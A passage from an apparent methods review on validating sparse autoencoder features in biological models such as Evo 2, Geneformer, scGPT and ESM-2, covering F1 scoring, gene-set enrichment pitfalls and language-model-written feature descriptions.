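| High share of G and C | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Without the subtraction, the search would pick the feature for bacterial DNA, which has the highest average inside coding sequence because all of the input is bacterial. The subtraction cancels anything equally common inside and outside the concept, but not properties that tend to occur with the concept. Coding sequence often contains more G and C than its surroundings, so a feature for base composition can survive the search and may even get a respectable F1. Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, names sequence composition as the artifact that a validator of DNA features has to rule out. Comparing coding sequence only with non-coding sequence of the same composition would remove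 this confound.

The difference also depends on the size of the activations. A feature that averages 10 inside and 8 outside outranks one that averages 1 inside and 0 outside, although the second separates the two groups far better. The F1 test can correct this, but only if the better feature is among those kept.

Brixi and colleagues adapted the search to each concept. For exons and introns, they ranked features by

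$$\sum_p f(p)\,(4m_p - 3)$$

where mₚ is 1 on labelled bases and 0 elsewhere. Activation on a labelled base counts once in the feature's favour, and activation elsewhere counts three times against it. The sum is positive only if more than three quarters of the feature's total activation falls on the label. This is a strict test for exon boundaries. For introns it can be very weak, because a feature with the same activation everywhere passes whenever introns fill more than three quarters of the segment.

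### The prophage feature and the scrambled spacers

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and a prophage is phage DNA that has become part of a bacterial genome. To find a feature for prophages, Brixi and colleagues took 100,000-base sequences from 100 randomly chosen genomes, each centred on a region that the program geNomad had identified as phage DNA. Feature f/19746 differed most in activity between phage regions and their surroundings. It was also more active in phage regions than in other stretches of the same length from the same genome. This comparison apparently used the same 100 genomes as the search, so it is not an independent test. The feature's activity on prophages in the *E. coli* genome is better evidence because those labels came from RefSeq instead of geNomad.

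The feature was also active outside the annotated regions. The three places where this activity was strongest contained genes typical of prophages, such as integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. These may be prophages that geNomad missed. But we can't use three hand-picked places to estimate what share of the feature's apparent false positives are real prophages.

f/19746 was active on CRISPR arrays too. Bacteria use these arrays as a record of past infections, storing short pieces of phage DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence. Evo 2 might have memorised the phage sequences, or it might have learned that whatever lies between such repeats tends to come from a phage. Brixi and colleagues edited one array in *E. coli* to distinguish these explanations.

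| Change to the array | Activity of f/19746 on the spacers |
|---|---|
| Scramble each spacer, keep the repeats | Unchanged |
| Keep the spacers, replace every repeat with the same scrambled sequence | Lost on the first two spacers |
| Keep the spacers, replace each repeat with a different scrambled sequence | Lost |

The natural spacers were neither necessary nor sufficient for the activity, which is strong evidence against memorisation at this location. The second edit suggests that Evo 2 detects a repeat only after the sequence has occurred a few times, and that almost any repeated sequence then produces the activity. The spacers' base composition cannot explain the results either, because the third edit left the spacers intact and still removed the activity.

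Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with phage sequences. In this CRISPR array, though, feature f/19746 responds to the arrangement of the repeats, whether or not the DNA between them came from a phage. It stays active after the last repeat, where there is no spacer. "Prophage" is therefore an incomplete description of the feature, and an F1 score against prophage annotations would not have revealed this.

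### Exons and introns in humans and a mammoth

For human genes, Brixi and colleagues searched 50 exon-rich segments of chromosome 1, each 8,192 bases long, for features that repeatedly ranked among the top 20. From these they chose one per concept by eye: f/15680 for coding sequence, f/28339 for introns, f/1050 for the start of an exon after an intron, and f/25666 for the end of an exon before an intron. The coding feature is also active on bacterial genes, which have a very different structure from human ones, so it is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of human exons.

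They then scored the four features on 1,000 human genes with at least five exons, counting any non-zero activation as active. A supplementary figure in the preprint plots the F1, precision and recall, but the preprint doesn't give the numerical values. Goodfire says the wider comparison with known concepts used domain-adjusted F1, whereas the preprint's methods for these four features count bases. This difference affects the scores for introns, as the random feature above illustrates. The weights of the mixed SAE are public as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so others can recompute the scores and add the missing comparison with an always-active feature.

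The researchers also defined one label to match the feature they were testing. They defined an exon start as the first 25 bases of the exon because f/1050 tends to be active over about that distance, but they defined an exon end as a single base. In the invented gene, a feature that is active on exactly the first 25 bases of the nine exons that follow an intron would have an F1 of 1.0 under the 25-base definition. If only the first base of each of those exons were labeled, the feature's precision would be 9/225 and its F1 would be 0.08.

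A wide label makes some sense because Evo 2 reads in one direction and can recognise an exon only after reading the end of the preceding intron, so its response may extend into the exon. But a score based on a wide label doesn't test whether the feature marks a precise boundary. Choosing the width on one set of genes and scoring on another would at least prevent the choice from inflating the result.

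To test whether the features work beyond humans, Brixi and colleagues applied them to the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. The features followed the exons and introns of the gene PDK3. This is weak evidence for the preprint's claim that the features are robust and general, because it covers one gene and the exon positions came from the African elephant, a close relative whose genome was in Evo 2's training data. The elephant genome was absent only from the SAE's training data. A feature that worked on elephants would almost certainly work on this gene in a mammoth.

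In a separate experiment in the preprint, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise exons from Evo 2's full activations rather than its SAE features. They tested it on eight species not used in its training, and its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Evo 2 evidently contains information about exons that transfers between species, but this result doesn't show how well f/15680 or any other single feature would do on the same species.

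### The frameshift feature

Cells read coding sequence in groups of three bases, called codons. Deleting one base shifts the reading frame and changes every codon that follows, which usually leaves the protein nonfunctional. Brixi and colleagues used a second SAE, trained only on eukaryotic DNA, to look for a feature that responds to such mutations.

The researchers introduced artificial mutations into human coding sequences and measured how each feature's average activation changed. Across 100 locations, they listed the 20 most responsive features for each type of mutation. They kept the features that were on the lists for both frameshifts and premature stop codons, which end a protein too early, and discarded any that were also on the lists for milder mutations. Three features remained, and they chose f/24278 for further study.

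This is the best-controlled of the Evo 2 searches. Each mutated sequence is compared with its own original, so the two hardly differ in base composition, gene or species. The experimenters also know exactly where the mutation is, which no genome database can guarantee. They used new sequences for the later tests, 100 to plot the response around the mutation and 500 to measure F1, so the scores are not inflated by testing the feature on the data used to pick it. As with the exon features, the preprint plots these scores but does not give their values.

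The scoring rule is lenient, though, because any non-zero activation within 100 bases after the mutation counts as a true positive. A feature active on a random 1% of bases would score a true positive 63% of the time, so the recall needs to be compared with how often the feature activates in the same windows of unmutated sequences.

It is also unclear whether f/24278 responds to the frameshift itself or to the stop codon that soon follows. Three of the 64 codons are stop codons, so a shifted frame reaches one after about 21 codons, or 64 bases, on average. In the preprint's plots, the feature becomes active immediately after a frameshift, which favours the first explanation. One could check this by selecting frameshifts whose first new stop codon is far away.

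### A benchmark of human annotations

Brixi and colleagues describe only a handful of the 32,768 features in detail. *Nature* published their paper in 2026, according to Arc Institute's post *Evo 2*. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented the same year at the machine learning conference ICML, is more systematic. It compares SAE features with Evo 2's raw activations on a benchmark of human genome annotations. The SAE features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 concept evaluations (76%), and 26 of those 42 had an F1 above 0.7.

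The SAE's advantage here is smaller than in Simon and Zou's protein results, where features covered nearly ten times as many concepts as neurons did. The SAE had no advantage in 13 of the 55 evaluations, and as with proteins, some of its overall advantage may come from having more candidates. How good a score of 0.7 is also depends on the label. It would be excellent for single-base splice sites, but for introns within genes, a feature active everywhere would score higher.

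Features from intermediate layers did particularly well in the benchmark, whereas layer 26 is fairly late in a 32-layer model. Training the SAE on several species and on longer sequences also improved its recovery of human annotations. Someone who finds no feature for a human concept should therefore try other layers and training data before concluding that the model has not learned it.

A feature can also match a label that should not occur in the data. *Decode-gLM* (2025) found features for more than 100 annotations in another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer. One matched a cytomegalovirus enhancer (a sequence that boosts gene activity), although the training data were supposed to exclude viral genomes. The researchers traced the feature to contamination in the reference databases, so the model had learned the sequence correctly and the description of its training data was wrong.

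### Motif matches and actual binding

Many DNA studies look for features that activate on transcription-factor motifs. Brixi and colleagues ran 1,000 human promoters, the regions just before genes, through Evo 2. For each feature active in at least 50 promoters, they collected the surrounding 31-base windows and combined them into a matrix of base frequencies. They ranked the matrices, inspected them by eye, then compared the selected ones with known motifs and found close matches.

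Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, tested a much smaller model, HyenaDNA-small-32k. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on its third layer and scored the features on human chromosome 14, using JASPAR motif sites as labels and an activation threshold of 0.15. Some features matched single bases, such as f/357, which was active on cytosines. Others matched motifs of zinc-finger and MADS-box transcription factors. Precision was relatively high and recall varied, but the paper gives the scores only in a figure.

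Finding a cytosine feature is a useful check that the procedure works, but we learn little about biology from it because the model receives each base's identity as input. The motif features are more interesting, but Guan and colleagues do not describe comparing features with neurons or testing the selected features on a separate chromosome, so luck may account for part of the best scores.

Both studies show that a model has features for sequences resembling known motifs, but not that a protein binds where those features are active. A JASPAR site is only a prediction of binding, so a feature that recognises the same string of bases can score perfectly even if no protein binds there. A specific sequence of eight bases, for example, occurs by chance about once per 65,536 bases on each strand, or roughly 95,000 times in the human genome. Whether a transcription factor binds at one of these places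 depends on whether the DNA is accessible in that cell and on which other proteins are present. Related transcription factors also have similar motifs, so a match may identify a family of factors but not the particular one.

*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* reports that the model Borzoi has features for both motifs and transposable elements, which are sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. If a transposable element contains a motif, a feature for the element will be active at many of the motif's sites, so it can match the motif annotation without representing the motif. Scoring the feature separately at motif sites inside and outside these elements would show which of the two it represents.

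A 2026 review, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, treats motif enrichment and overlap with annotations as indirect evidence. Measured binding is a better label. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, checks SAE features against ChIP-seq peaks for the factor CTCF in K562, a human leukaemia cell line. However, these peaks are usually much wider than the CTCF motif.

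Each set of binding peaks applies to one cell type. A model that receives only DNA has the same activations for a given sequence in every cell type, so a feature may be active at a CTCF site that is empty in K562 but occupied in liver cells. Scoring against K562 peaks alone would count this as a false positive. Pooling peaks from many cell types reduces such errors, and reporting which cell types were used helps readers judge the errors that remain.

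## Testing a feature's gene list for enrichment

In a single-cell model, each input position is a gene, so researchers have no annotated stretch of sequence to compare a feature with. Instead, they average the feature's activation on each gene over many cells, list the genes with the highest averages, and look for a property these genes share. They can do the same with proteins if a feature has one activation per protein instead of one per residue. Biologists have tested gene lists this way since 1999, usually lists of genes whose activity changed in an experiment. Most of the mistakes they have documented can also happen with a feature's gene list.

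### The hypergeometric test

Suppose the background set contains N genes, of which K carry a term such as "cell cycle". A feature's list contains n genes, of which k carry the term. If the list were a random draw from the background, the probability of finding at least k such genes would be

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric test, also called the one-sided Fisher's exact test. The table shows it applied to a feature's top 20 genes with two backgrounds.

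| | All human genes | Genes the model received |
|---|---|---|
| **Background genes (N)** | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| **Genes with the term (K)** | 200 | 100 |
| **Expected among 20 random genes** | 0.2 | 1 |
| **p if 3 of the 20 carry the term** | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| **p if 5 of the 20 carry the term** | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

The feature's list is the same in both columns, but three genes are 15 times the expected number in the first and only 3 times the expected number in the second, where the result could easily be chance. The cells in the data use that process a lot, so the term is more common among the genes the model received, which raises the expected number in the second column.

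### Which genes belong in the background

The background should contain only genes that could have appeared in the list. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, give three reasons why many genes can't appear. A measuring technology covers some kinds of genes better than others and detects some of the covered genes unreliably, and each tissue expresses only its own subset of genes. They criticise a study of human liver whose enriched processes would be expected from any list of genes active in liver.

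Single-cell models have the same three problems. A model can receive only the genes in its vocabulary. Many models also cut off the input after a fixed number of genes, which drops weakly active genes from the input for most cells. If all the cells come from one cell line, the gene lists will reflect what that line does.

The choice of background can change most of the results. In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) describe an example in which a background of detected genes gave 207 significant pathways, and a background of all annotated genes added 601 false ones. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) compared the two backgrounds on seven datasets. Of all the results found with either background, an average of only 44% were found with both. They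 warn that the problem is worse for single-cell data, where an experiment may detect only a few thousand genes. Of 197 published analyses they examined, 8 described an appropriate background.

A validator can check for this bias by testing the background as if it were a feature's gene list, with the whole genome as the reference. If a term comes out as enriched, a whole-genome background would attach it to many features. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* applies this check to three sets of genes detected in human muscle. Each set had its own biases, and only some of those biases reflected muscle biology.

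A gene that occurs in only 3 of 2,000 cells can reach the top 20 because its average activation is high by chance. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences for both the gene list and the background prevents this.

### Using the whole ranking

Twenty genes is an arbitrary cutoff, and a low one. Bora and colleagues found that lists of 700 to 900 genes worked best in a typical gene-expression experiment, because short lists share too few genes with most pathways to reach significance. A feature may respond to far fewer genes than that, so the right length depends on the feature. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, a post about another single-cell model, sets the length from the activations themselves. If F_ij is the activation of feature i on gene j, the effective number of genes is

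$$\mathrm{PR}_i = \frac{\big(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\big)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}$$

This gives 1 for a feature active on a single gene and 100 for one that is equally active on 100 genes. The median over 5,120 features was about 25, but some features spread over thousands of genes.

Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) needs no cutoff. As *Pathway Analysis of Expression Data* explains, one ranks all genes and goes down the ranking with a running sum, which rises at each gene that carries the term and falls at each gene that does not. For a term T carried by K of N genes, the sum after i genes is

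$$S(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \le i,\; g_j \in T} |r_j|^w}{\sum_{g_j \in T} |r_j|^w} \;-\; \frac{\text{genes without the term among the first } i}{N-K}$$

where g_j is the gene at rank j, r_j is its score (here the feature's average activation), and w sets how much the size of the score matters. The enrichment score is the value of S(i) farthest from zero. Suppose there are ten genes and those at ranks 1, 2 and 5 carry the term. With w = 0, each of them adds 1/3 and each of the other seven subtracts 1/7. The sum peaks at rank 5 with 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. One then shuffles the data many times and counts how often the score is at least as high.

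Rank-based tests usually detect more of the enriched gene sets than hypergeometric tests do. In simulations from *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024), a rank-based test had 64% higher recall than a correctly implemented hypergeometric test, at similar precision. The gain may be smaller for SAE features, because a sparse feature can have an average activation of zero on most genes. The order of those genes is then arbitrary, so the ranking contains little information beyond the genes at the top.

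### Two null hypotheses

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two kinds of test. A competitive test compares a gene set with the remaining genes, and its null hypothesis is that genes in the set are no more strongly associated with the outcome than other genes. A self-contained test considers the set on its own, and its null hypothesis is that none of the genes in the set is associated with the outcome.

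Suppose 30% of all genes differ in expression between cells where a feature is active and cells where it is inactive. If 30 of a term's 100 genes differ, the competitive null hypothesis is true, because the term's genes differ exactly as often as other genes, but the self-contained null hypothesis is false, because some of the term's genes differ. A self-contained test could therefore link almost every large term to the feature, so naming the feature requires a competitive test. *Harnessing the complexity of gene expression data from cancer* classifies both the hypergeometric test and GSEA as competitive.

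Competitive and self-contained tests also usually differ in their sampling units. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* points out that the competitive hypothesis treats genes as the random sample, whereas the self-contained hypothesis treats the experimental samples, such as patients, as the random sample. The p-value of a feature's gene list therefore describes what would happen with another random draw of genes, not whether the same term would be enriched with new cells or a newly trained SAE.

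### Correlated genes

Treating genes as a random sample also assumes they are independent. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* summarises Goeman and Bühlmann's objection that this assumption is untenable and causes serious errors in the p-values. The expression levels of genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together, so these genes tend to enter a list together.

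The error can be large. For example, the 2,000 background genes might form 400 groups of five that always occur together, with the term covering 20 of these groups, or 100 genes. A feature that picks four groups at random would then have a list of 20 genes, and 19% of the time at least five of them would carry the term. The hypergeometric test gives such a list a p-value of 0.002 or less.

Single-cell models learn from co-expression (genes being active in the same cells), so their features are especially likely to pick up whole groups of co-expressed genes. The resulting label can still describe the genes fairly, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the pathway itself, because any method that groups co-expressed genes would often produce the same label.

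### Overlapping terms

Because Gene Ontology terms form a hierarchy, a list enriched for "mitotic spindle organization" will often also be enriched for broader cell-cycle terms. It will often match similar pathways in other databases too. These results all come from the same few genes. Bora and colleagues recommend checking how much the significant gene sets overlap before interpreting them. For a feature, one can keep the most specific significant term and list the genes responsible for its enrichment.

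*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* warns that a feature can also count as annotated because of a very general term, such as "cellular process". A short gene list and a correct background partly protect against this. If 80% of a model's input genes carry the term, a list in which all 20 genes carry it has a p-value of about 0.01. If a whole-genome background puts the share at 50%, the p-value for the same list falls to about 0.000001.

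### Correcting for many terms and many features

A database contains thousands of terms, and some will match any list by chance. Bora and colleagues tested random gene lists against the Reactome pathway database. At p < 0.01, they found an average of 10.4 significant pathways without correction for multiple testing and 0.02 with it.

The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false results among the accepted ones, the false discovery rate, below a chosen level such as 5%. One sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

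$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts every result up to that rank. If a feature matches only one of 2,000 terms, the p-value has to be below 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025. In the example with 20 genes, 5 would have to carry the term under the whole-genome background and 8 under the correct one.

Ziemann and colleagues found that some popular software, when correcting for multiple testing, counts only the terms that share at least one gene with the list. The error is largest for short lists and small terms. If only 150 of the 2,000 terms share a gene with a feature's top 20, the significance threshold rises from 0.05/2,000 to 0.05/150, and a term needs 6 shared genes instead of 8 to pass.

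Testing thousands of features adds a second layer of multiple testing. By default, *paraORA*, a 2026 program for testing many gene lists, corrects within each list separately. A feature unrelated to any term then still has up to a 5% chance of receiving a label, so up to 230 of 4,608 such features would be labelled. If the validator also corrects separately within each of five databases, the chance per feature rises to as much as 23%, assuming the databases are independent. Papers should therefore report whether the correction covered one feature, one database, or all features and databases together.

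### Results that change with the database

Curators keep adding and revising annotations, so the same list can gain or lose a label without any change in the model. The feature with 3 of its 20 genes in a term that covers 100 of 2,000 genes has a p-value of 0.07. If a new release adds the term to 50 more genes, none of them in the list, the p-value rises to 0.19, but it falls to 0.003 if the release adds the term to just two genes, both in the list.

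Gene names also change. Bora and colleagues cite a DNA methylation array on which 14.4% of the gene names changed within eight years, and software doesn't recognise outdated names. They also note that Reactome keeps growing, while the copy of the KEGG pathways in one widely used collection hasn't changed since 2010. Wijesooriya and colleagues found that only 18 of 235 analyses reported the version of the gene sets they used. A feature catalogue needs to report this version so that readers can tell whether a different annotation rate comes from a better SAE or a newer database.

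### What "annotated" means in the Geneformer and scGPT atlas

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the largest application of these tests to features. Kendiukhov trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12, producing an atlas of 82,525 Geneformer features and 24,527 scGPT features. These totals mostly reflect the chosen dictionary sizes. Geneformer's 18 dictionaries have 4,608 features each, or 82,944 in total, of which 419 were never active in a test sample.

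For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and applied the one-sided Fisher test. The labels came from the Gene Ontology, the pathway databases KEGG and Reactome, the protein-interaction database STRING, and TRRUST, which lists transcription factors and the genes they regulate. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's had at least one significant term.

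The paper does not state the background gene set. It reports using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but not whether the correction was applied to each feature separately or to all features together, and it does not give the release of the Gene Ontology, KEGG or Reactome. The published rates are hard to interpret without these details, though others can check them in the public code.

The missing detail about the correction probably matters less than the missing background. Correction within each feature would falsely label at most about 4,100 of Geneformer's features, or five times as many if it also ran separately for each database. Both figures are well below the 43,241 that were labelled. Correction over all features together limits the share of false feature-term pairs to 5%, but the share of falsely labelled features can be higher. Geneformer's atlas contains 336,067 significant pairs,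 and 5% of these is about 16,800. If each false pair belonged to a different feature and was that feature's only label, 39% of the labelled features would be falsely labelled. The real share is probably much lower, since labelled features have almost eight significant terms on average.

A whole-genome background could have a larger effect. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 cells of the leukaemia line K562, which averaged 2,028 genes per cell. Together the cells contain more genes than that, so the distortion would be smaller than in the earlier example with 2,000 genes. The background would still favour terms for processes that are very active in K562 cells, such as cell division and protein production.

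Some of Kendiukhov's comparisons suggest that the test does not annotate every feature. He identified 189 Geneformer features that point in nearly the same direction as one of the main axes of variation in the activations, and only 14.3% of them were annotated. The rate was 3.7% among the few first-layer features that reappeared in at least four layers. These groups are small and may be unusual in other ways, so random gene lists from the same cells would give a better estimate of the rate expected by chance.

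Even a correct p-value would show only that the term is more common in the list than in the background. Suppose 5 of a feature's top 20 genes carry a term that 100 of the 2,000 background genes carry. As a prediction of which genes carry the term, the list has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.08. This feature would count as annotated under a whole-genome background. Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5 to count a protein feature as annotated, so the annotation rates in the two studies measure very different things.

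The named examples vary in quality. Feature F3717 is labeled "cell cycle", and its top genes include CDK1 and CDC20, both well-known regulators of cell division. Feature F1116 is labeled "B cell activation", although K562 cells are not B cells and the top genes shown for the feature (ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1) are not specific to B cells. Publishing the number of matching genes next to each label would make such cases easier to spot.

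Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's annotation rate is lower because it receives continuous expression values instead of a ranking of genes. But the scGPT activations came from immune, kidney and lung cells and the Geneformer ones from a single cell line, so the gene lists had different backgrounds. Attributing the difference to the models would require testing both on the same cells. Differences between Geneformer's layers are easier to interpret because the cells and the test were the same. The rate falls from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% in layer 8, recovers to 56.2% in layer 11 and ends at 47.0%.

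Kendiukhov also set 50 features to zero, one at a time, in layer 11 of Geneformer, and did the same in layer 7 of scGPT. He compared the effect on genes that carry the feature's term with the effect on all other genes. In Geneformer, the median effect was 2.36 times as large on the term's genes. In scGPT it was 0.98 times as large, which he attributes partly to having used the same expression value for every gene. The Geneformer result may partly reflect how the features were labeled. Each feature got its label because several of its top 20 genes carry the term, and removing the feature should affect those 20 genes most because it is most active on them. Leaving them out of the comparison would show whether the effect extends to the term's other genes.

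The atlas also lacks a comparison with neurons. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports one for AIDO.Cell, where about 64% of SAE features and about 34% of the raw activation coordinates had a significant Gene Ontology term. The SAE roughly doubles the rate, but about a third of the coordinates pass without one, so an annotation rate means little without this comparison. Kendiukhov argues, partly from gene-silencing experiments, that the atlas's features capture co-expression and pathway membership but very little about which genes regulate which.

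### Ranking genes by their influence on a feature

Some SAEs work on a single vector for the whole cell, so their features are active on cells instead of genes, and the validator first has to find out which genes matter to each feature. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression* (2024) introduced scFeatureLens, a program that labels such features automatically from ontologies. It builds its gene lists by comparing expression between groups of cells, so a list can include genes that differ between the groups but have no effect on the feature.

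Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, measured this effect directly. They studied scGPT and scVI, a smaller model that compresses a cell's expression profile into 50 numbers. (They call SAE features "concepts".) Their method has four steps:

1. Take the ten cells in which the feature is most active.
2. For each, find the three most similar cells in which the feature is inactive.
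3. Replace the expression of one gene at a time with its value in the similar cell, and record how much the feature's activation falls.
4. Average the falls for each gene, rank the genes by them, and run GSEA on the ranking.

If replacing one gene lowers a feature's activation from 2.0 to 1.2, that gene scores 0.8. This score is better evidence of a gene's influence on the feature than a difference in expression is. But it can miss genes that substitute for one another. If either of two genes is enough to activate the feature, replacing just one of them doesn't change its activation.

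An immunologist examined 20 randomly chosen features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret. Features also did better than neurons on the enrichment test. Still, nearly half of the features could not be interpreted either by the immunologist or with the test. Claye and colleagues think gaps in biological knowledge explain some of these failures.

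The enrichment results are better read as a comparison between features and neurons than as a count of correctly labelled features. Claye and colleagues used uncorrected p-values. The main text gives cutoffs of 0.005 for a weak annotation and 0.00005 for a strong one, but the figure caption gives 0.005 for both. Among 1,000 unrelated terms, about five would pass the weaker cutoff by chance. The comparison is still useful because neurons could pass by chance in the same way.

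Small terms also limit the test. On average, only 3.6 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT receives belong to a given Gene Ontology process, compared with 9.1 of scVI's 8,000. With so few genes, one or two can determine whether a feature gets a label. Unlike Kendiukhov, Claye and colleagues name the release of the Gene Ontology collection they used, which is from 2025.

### Gene Ontology terms for whole proteins

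Protein models can also have features for whole sequences. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2's activations for whole proteins as well as for single residues. Many of the whole-protein features were closely associated with Gene Ontology terms at all levels of the hierarchy. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

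Associations at all levels arise partly because of the hierarchy, since a feature that detects only one kind of kinase will also be associated with the broader kinase terms. Showing that a feature represents the broader term would require evidence that it is active on other kinds of kinases too.

The correlated-genes problem is also stronger with protein families. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 families of 20 proteins each, and all the proteins in ten of the families carry a certain term. A feature whose top 20 proteins all come from one of those ten families has a hypergeometric p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. Counting each family once, instead of each protein, gives a more realistic p-value of 0.01, because a family chosen at random has a 1% chance of carrying the term.

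## Labelling features in words with language models

Simon and Zou could not match more than 80% of the features to a Swiss-Prot concept. Many of these unmatched features may respond to something real that no database term covers. Feature 8386, for example, is active on a stretch of chain that coils in repeats of six residues. Swiss-Prot has no annotation for this structure, and the proteins that contain it have various functions. Other features mark only one part of an annotated domain. A sentence can describe such patterns more exactly than a database term, so Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions for a sample of features.

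### Why the language model needs database records

A language model can label a text model's features by reading the passages that activate each one and describing what those passages have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline that does this at scale and introduces five ways to score the labels.

This labelling works less well with a string of amino acids. Suppose a feature is active on a glycine at position 291 of one protein and position 304 of another. Glycines are common, and the residues around these two may differ even if both proteins have the same function. The residues that form a binding site can also be far apart in the chain. A language model might recognise a well-known sequence or look it up with a search tool, but it would then rely on what people have written about the protein rather than on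 the residues themselves.

Simon and Zou therefore supplied each protein's Swiss-Prot record, which includes text that their F1 procedure could not use, such as an account of the protein's function and the reaction it catalyses. Setlur and colleagues point out that the descriptions then depend on the existing literature, which covers some genes far more thoroughly than others.

### Describe, then predict

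A fluent description can be wrong, so Simon and Zou tested whether each one helped to predict the feature's activation on new proteins. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Scan 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and note the feature's highest activation in each, on its scale from 0 to 1. Pick two proteins from each tenth of the scale, except for the top tenth, which contributes ten. Add ten random proteins in which the feature is inactive.
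2. Give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table with the proteins' records, their highest activations, and the positions and identities of the activated residues. Ask for a description and a one-sentence summary.
3. Give Claude the description and the records of a second set of proteins, chosen in the same way, without their activations. Ask it to estimate the feature's highest activation in each protein.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation r between the estimated and the measured values.

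The proteins with weak activations help show how specific a feature is. If Claude were given only the strongest examples, it might describe a feature that responds to barrel-shaped proteins in general as one that detects a single kind of receptor.

Across 1,200 randomly selected features, the median correlation was 0.72. Simon and Zou excluded features when they could find fewer than 20 proteins with a peak activation above 0.7, so the result does not cover the rarest features. The best of their published examples, a feature for a conserved motif in Nudix hydrolases (a family of enzymes), reached 0.98.

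These correlations were almost unrelated to how well the same features matched Swiss-Prot concepts (r = 0.11). Simon and Zou conclude that descriptions can work for features that the database does not cover. This is plausible, but the two scores also measure different things, since F1 depends on which residues are active and the description score uses one number per protein. Feature 1503, the near-perfect detector of one group of bacterial membrane receptors, has a description score of only 0.73.

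According to Claude's summary, feature 1503 activates on the loops outside the cell that bind the transported substance. Swiss-Prot annotates the whole barrel, including the loops, as one continuous domain, so both labels could be right. But neither score can confirm that the feature activates on the loops, because neither depends on where in the domain the feature is active.

### What a correlation of 0.72 requires

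Claude had the same kinds of records when it predicted activations as when it wrote the description, including the protein's name, gene names, family, function, Gene Ontology terms and accession number. If a description contains the term "Nudix hydrolases", Claude can look for proteins whose records contain it too. The rest of the description, including anything about the active residues, may not affect the prediction.

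We can estimate how much this would help a predictor. The sampling scheme gives a test set of 38 proteins, 10 of them inactive. We assume that each active protein's highest activation lies in the middle of its tenth of the scale, and that the predictor can answer only yes or no.

| What the predictor knows about each protein | Correlation with the true activation |
|---|---|
| Whether the feature is active at all | 0.71 |
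| Whether the activation is above 0.5 | 0.92 |

A predictor that can only tell active from inactive proteins would do about as well as the median description, which had a correlation of 0.72. A predictor can therefore reach that correlation without information about where in the protein the feature is active or how strongly. Claude gave graded estimates and probably made different errors, so the comparison does not show that Claude was only separating active from inactive proteins.

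Simon and Zou suggest that feature 8386 scored lower than the two other features they illustrate because missing annotations and the diverse functions of its proteins made prediction harder. Even an accurate description could score low, because the records do not list which proteins contain the structure.

In Simon and Zou's preprint, Claude linked one feature to sugar-transferring enzymes. For most of the proteins that activated it, the only evidence for this function was in the text of their records. The preprint's PREreview reviewers asked where this evidence came from and whether the proteins were simply very similar in sequence.

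### Checks on a description

Replacing the description with the family name alone is a better control than leaving it out. With no description, Claude has nothing to base its answers on and will score near zero, so almost any description would seem valuable. If "Nudix hydrolases" scores 0.97 and the full description 0.98, the test supports the family name but not the rest of the description.

One can also remove names, accession numbers, families, function text and Gene Ontology terms from the records, leaving the sequence and the annotated positions. Some leakage would remain, since an annotated "Nudix box" reveals the family and a language model may recognise a well-known sequence. A large fall in the score would be ambiguous, because the description might be correct but hard to apply to a bare sequence, so this check is most informative when the score stays high.

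Simon and Zou drew the inactive proteins at random, so most will have come from unrelated families and been easy to reject. A harder test would use close relatives in which the feature is inactive. For a feature said to detect the catalytic residues of kinases, these could be kinases that have lost those residues. A description that names only the family would predict high activations for kinases with and without the residues. If the feature is also active in kinases without them, the description is wrong about the catalytic residues.

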